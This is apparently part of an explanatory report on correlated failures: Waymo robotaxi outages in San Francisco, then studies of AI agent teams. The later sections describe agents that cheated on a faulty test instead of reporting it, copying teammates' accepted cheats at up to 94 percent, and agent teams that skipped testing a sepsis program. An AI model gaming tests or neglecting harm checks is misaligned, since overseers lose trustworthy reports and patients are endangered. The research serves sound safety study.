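The stops interfered with emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold.

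The filings do not show how much worse the robotaxis made the evening than human-driven taxis would have, and SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the stranded robotaxis from those of the power cut.

Two fleets can have the same average number of failures but very different worst days. The following figures are invented and describe fleets of 1,000 cars each.

| Invented example | Cars stall independently | Cars all stall together |
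|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given car stalls on a given day | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average stalls per day | 1 | 1 |
| Typical worst day in three years | 5 or 6 stalls | 1,000 stalls |

If every stall caused the same harm, the fleets would have equal expected harm. But an ambulance can usually drive around one stalled car, and it can't get through a district full of them. Harm per stall therefore probably rises with the number of cars that stall at once, and an average measured on ordinary days will be too low. Human drivers also have linked accidents, for example on icy roads, but they do not all depend on the same queue for permission to move.

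Other problems that affected several cars at once followed in 2026. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how holiday gridlock in July drained the batteries of idling robotaxis, which then blocked traffic for hours. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm in November. SFMTA wants operators to prepare emergency plans that scale with their fleets, because the risk of a system-wide failure grows with the number of vehicles.

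A shared fault can also take the whole fleet off the road. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways after its cars had trouble with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The order does not contradict the favourable results of the published crash comparison, which covers only surface streets. If a regulator removed cars that were safer than human drivers, crashes could rise as people drove themselves instead. The regulator may still have good reason to stop every car over a serious fault, since all of them could have it.

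### Agents that work in groups

Multiplying one agent's incident rate by the number of agents assumes that each agent behaves as it would alone. Two experiments published in November 2026 found large exceptions to this assumption.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. In one task, they had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, catching 95 percent of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the goals. The second task, recommending news articles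 that were popular but not misinformation, was also impossible to do fully. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

| Claude model | Sepsis cases caught, team minus single agent | Recommendations free of misinformation, team minus single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points | −3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 points | −12 to −17 points |
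| Opus 4.1 | −5 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point | −12 to −17 points |

With Mythos Preview, the team's programs missed about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did. On the news task, the same model had the smallest gap between the team and the single agent, so a team's good result on one task is a poor predictor of its result on another.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it. When the analysis accounted for those three behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. The evidence for this explanation was weaker on the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole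 program, and having the manager write a safety specification first, raised the average sepsis score by 32 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues chose two tasks on which earlier research had already found a gap, so their results do not show how common such gaps are. They tested only Claude models and no human teams. People in groups also leave problems to one another, so the gap between a team of agents and a team of people could be much smaller.

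*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how agents copy one another's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' submissions.

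| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always labelled as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |

A company that tested these agents one at a time would expect about 7 cheats from 100 agents, but it could get 94 if all 100 saw an accepted cheat. The reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats it read, but other agents still copied them. A system that catches bad work therefore also needs to keep that work away from other agents, or at least test whether seeing it changes what they do.

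Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. When they posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share reached only 12 percent.

How far cheating spreads depends on the model and the task. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it. The instructions also mattered. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else do it. The exercises were artificial, so the results show how a fault can spread but not how much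 damage it would do.

### Correcting every copy

A major advantage of shared software is that a company can correct a fault in every copy once it finds it, much faster than anyone could retrain every human driver in a city. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other because the software had misjudged how the truck would move. Waymo updated its whole fleet within a few weeks and later filed a recall.

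This changes how harm grows with exposure. If a company always fixed a fault after the second crash, that fault would cause about two crashes whether the fleet had 100 cars or 10,000, plus any more that happened before the update reached the cars. Human drivers mostly learn from their own mistakes, so doubling the number of inexperienced drivers roughly doubles the number of mistakes.

After the power cut, Waymo added an alert for sudden increases in requests for help with dark traffic signals. It also made it possible to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there would send fewer requests. These changes address the cause of the backlog and apply to the whole fleet, but they would not stop a car from running out of charge or driving into a flood. An update can also introduce a new fault into every car, so it makes sense to install it on a small part of the fleet first.

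A company that can correct a fault quickly may not do so. According to SFMTA, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times in June 2025, six months before the power cut, and spent a total of 38 minutes on the calls without getting an effective response. The hotline failed again in December.

Groups of agents can be harder to correct because copies of a mistake may remain in their shared files. In one of Vaid's experiments, the share of agents that copied a cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the agent responsible. A company that fixed the faulty test would remove the reason to cheat on that problem, but it would still have to find and replace the code that agents had already copied.
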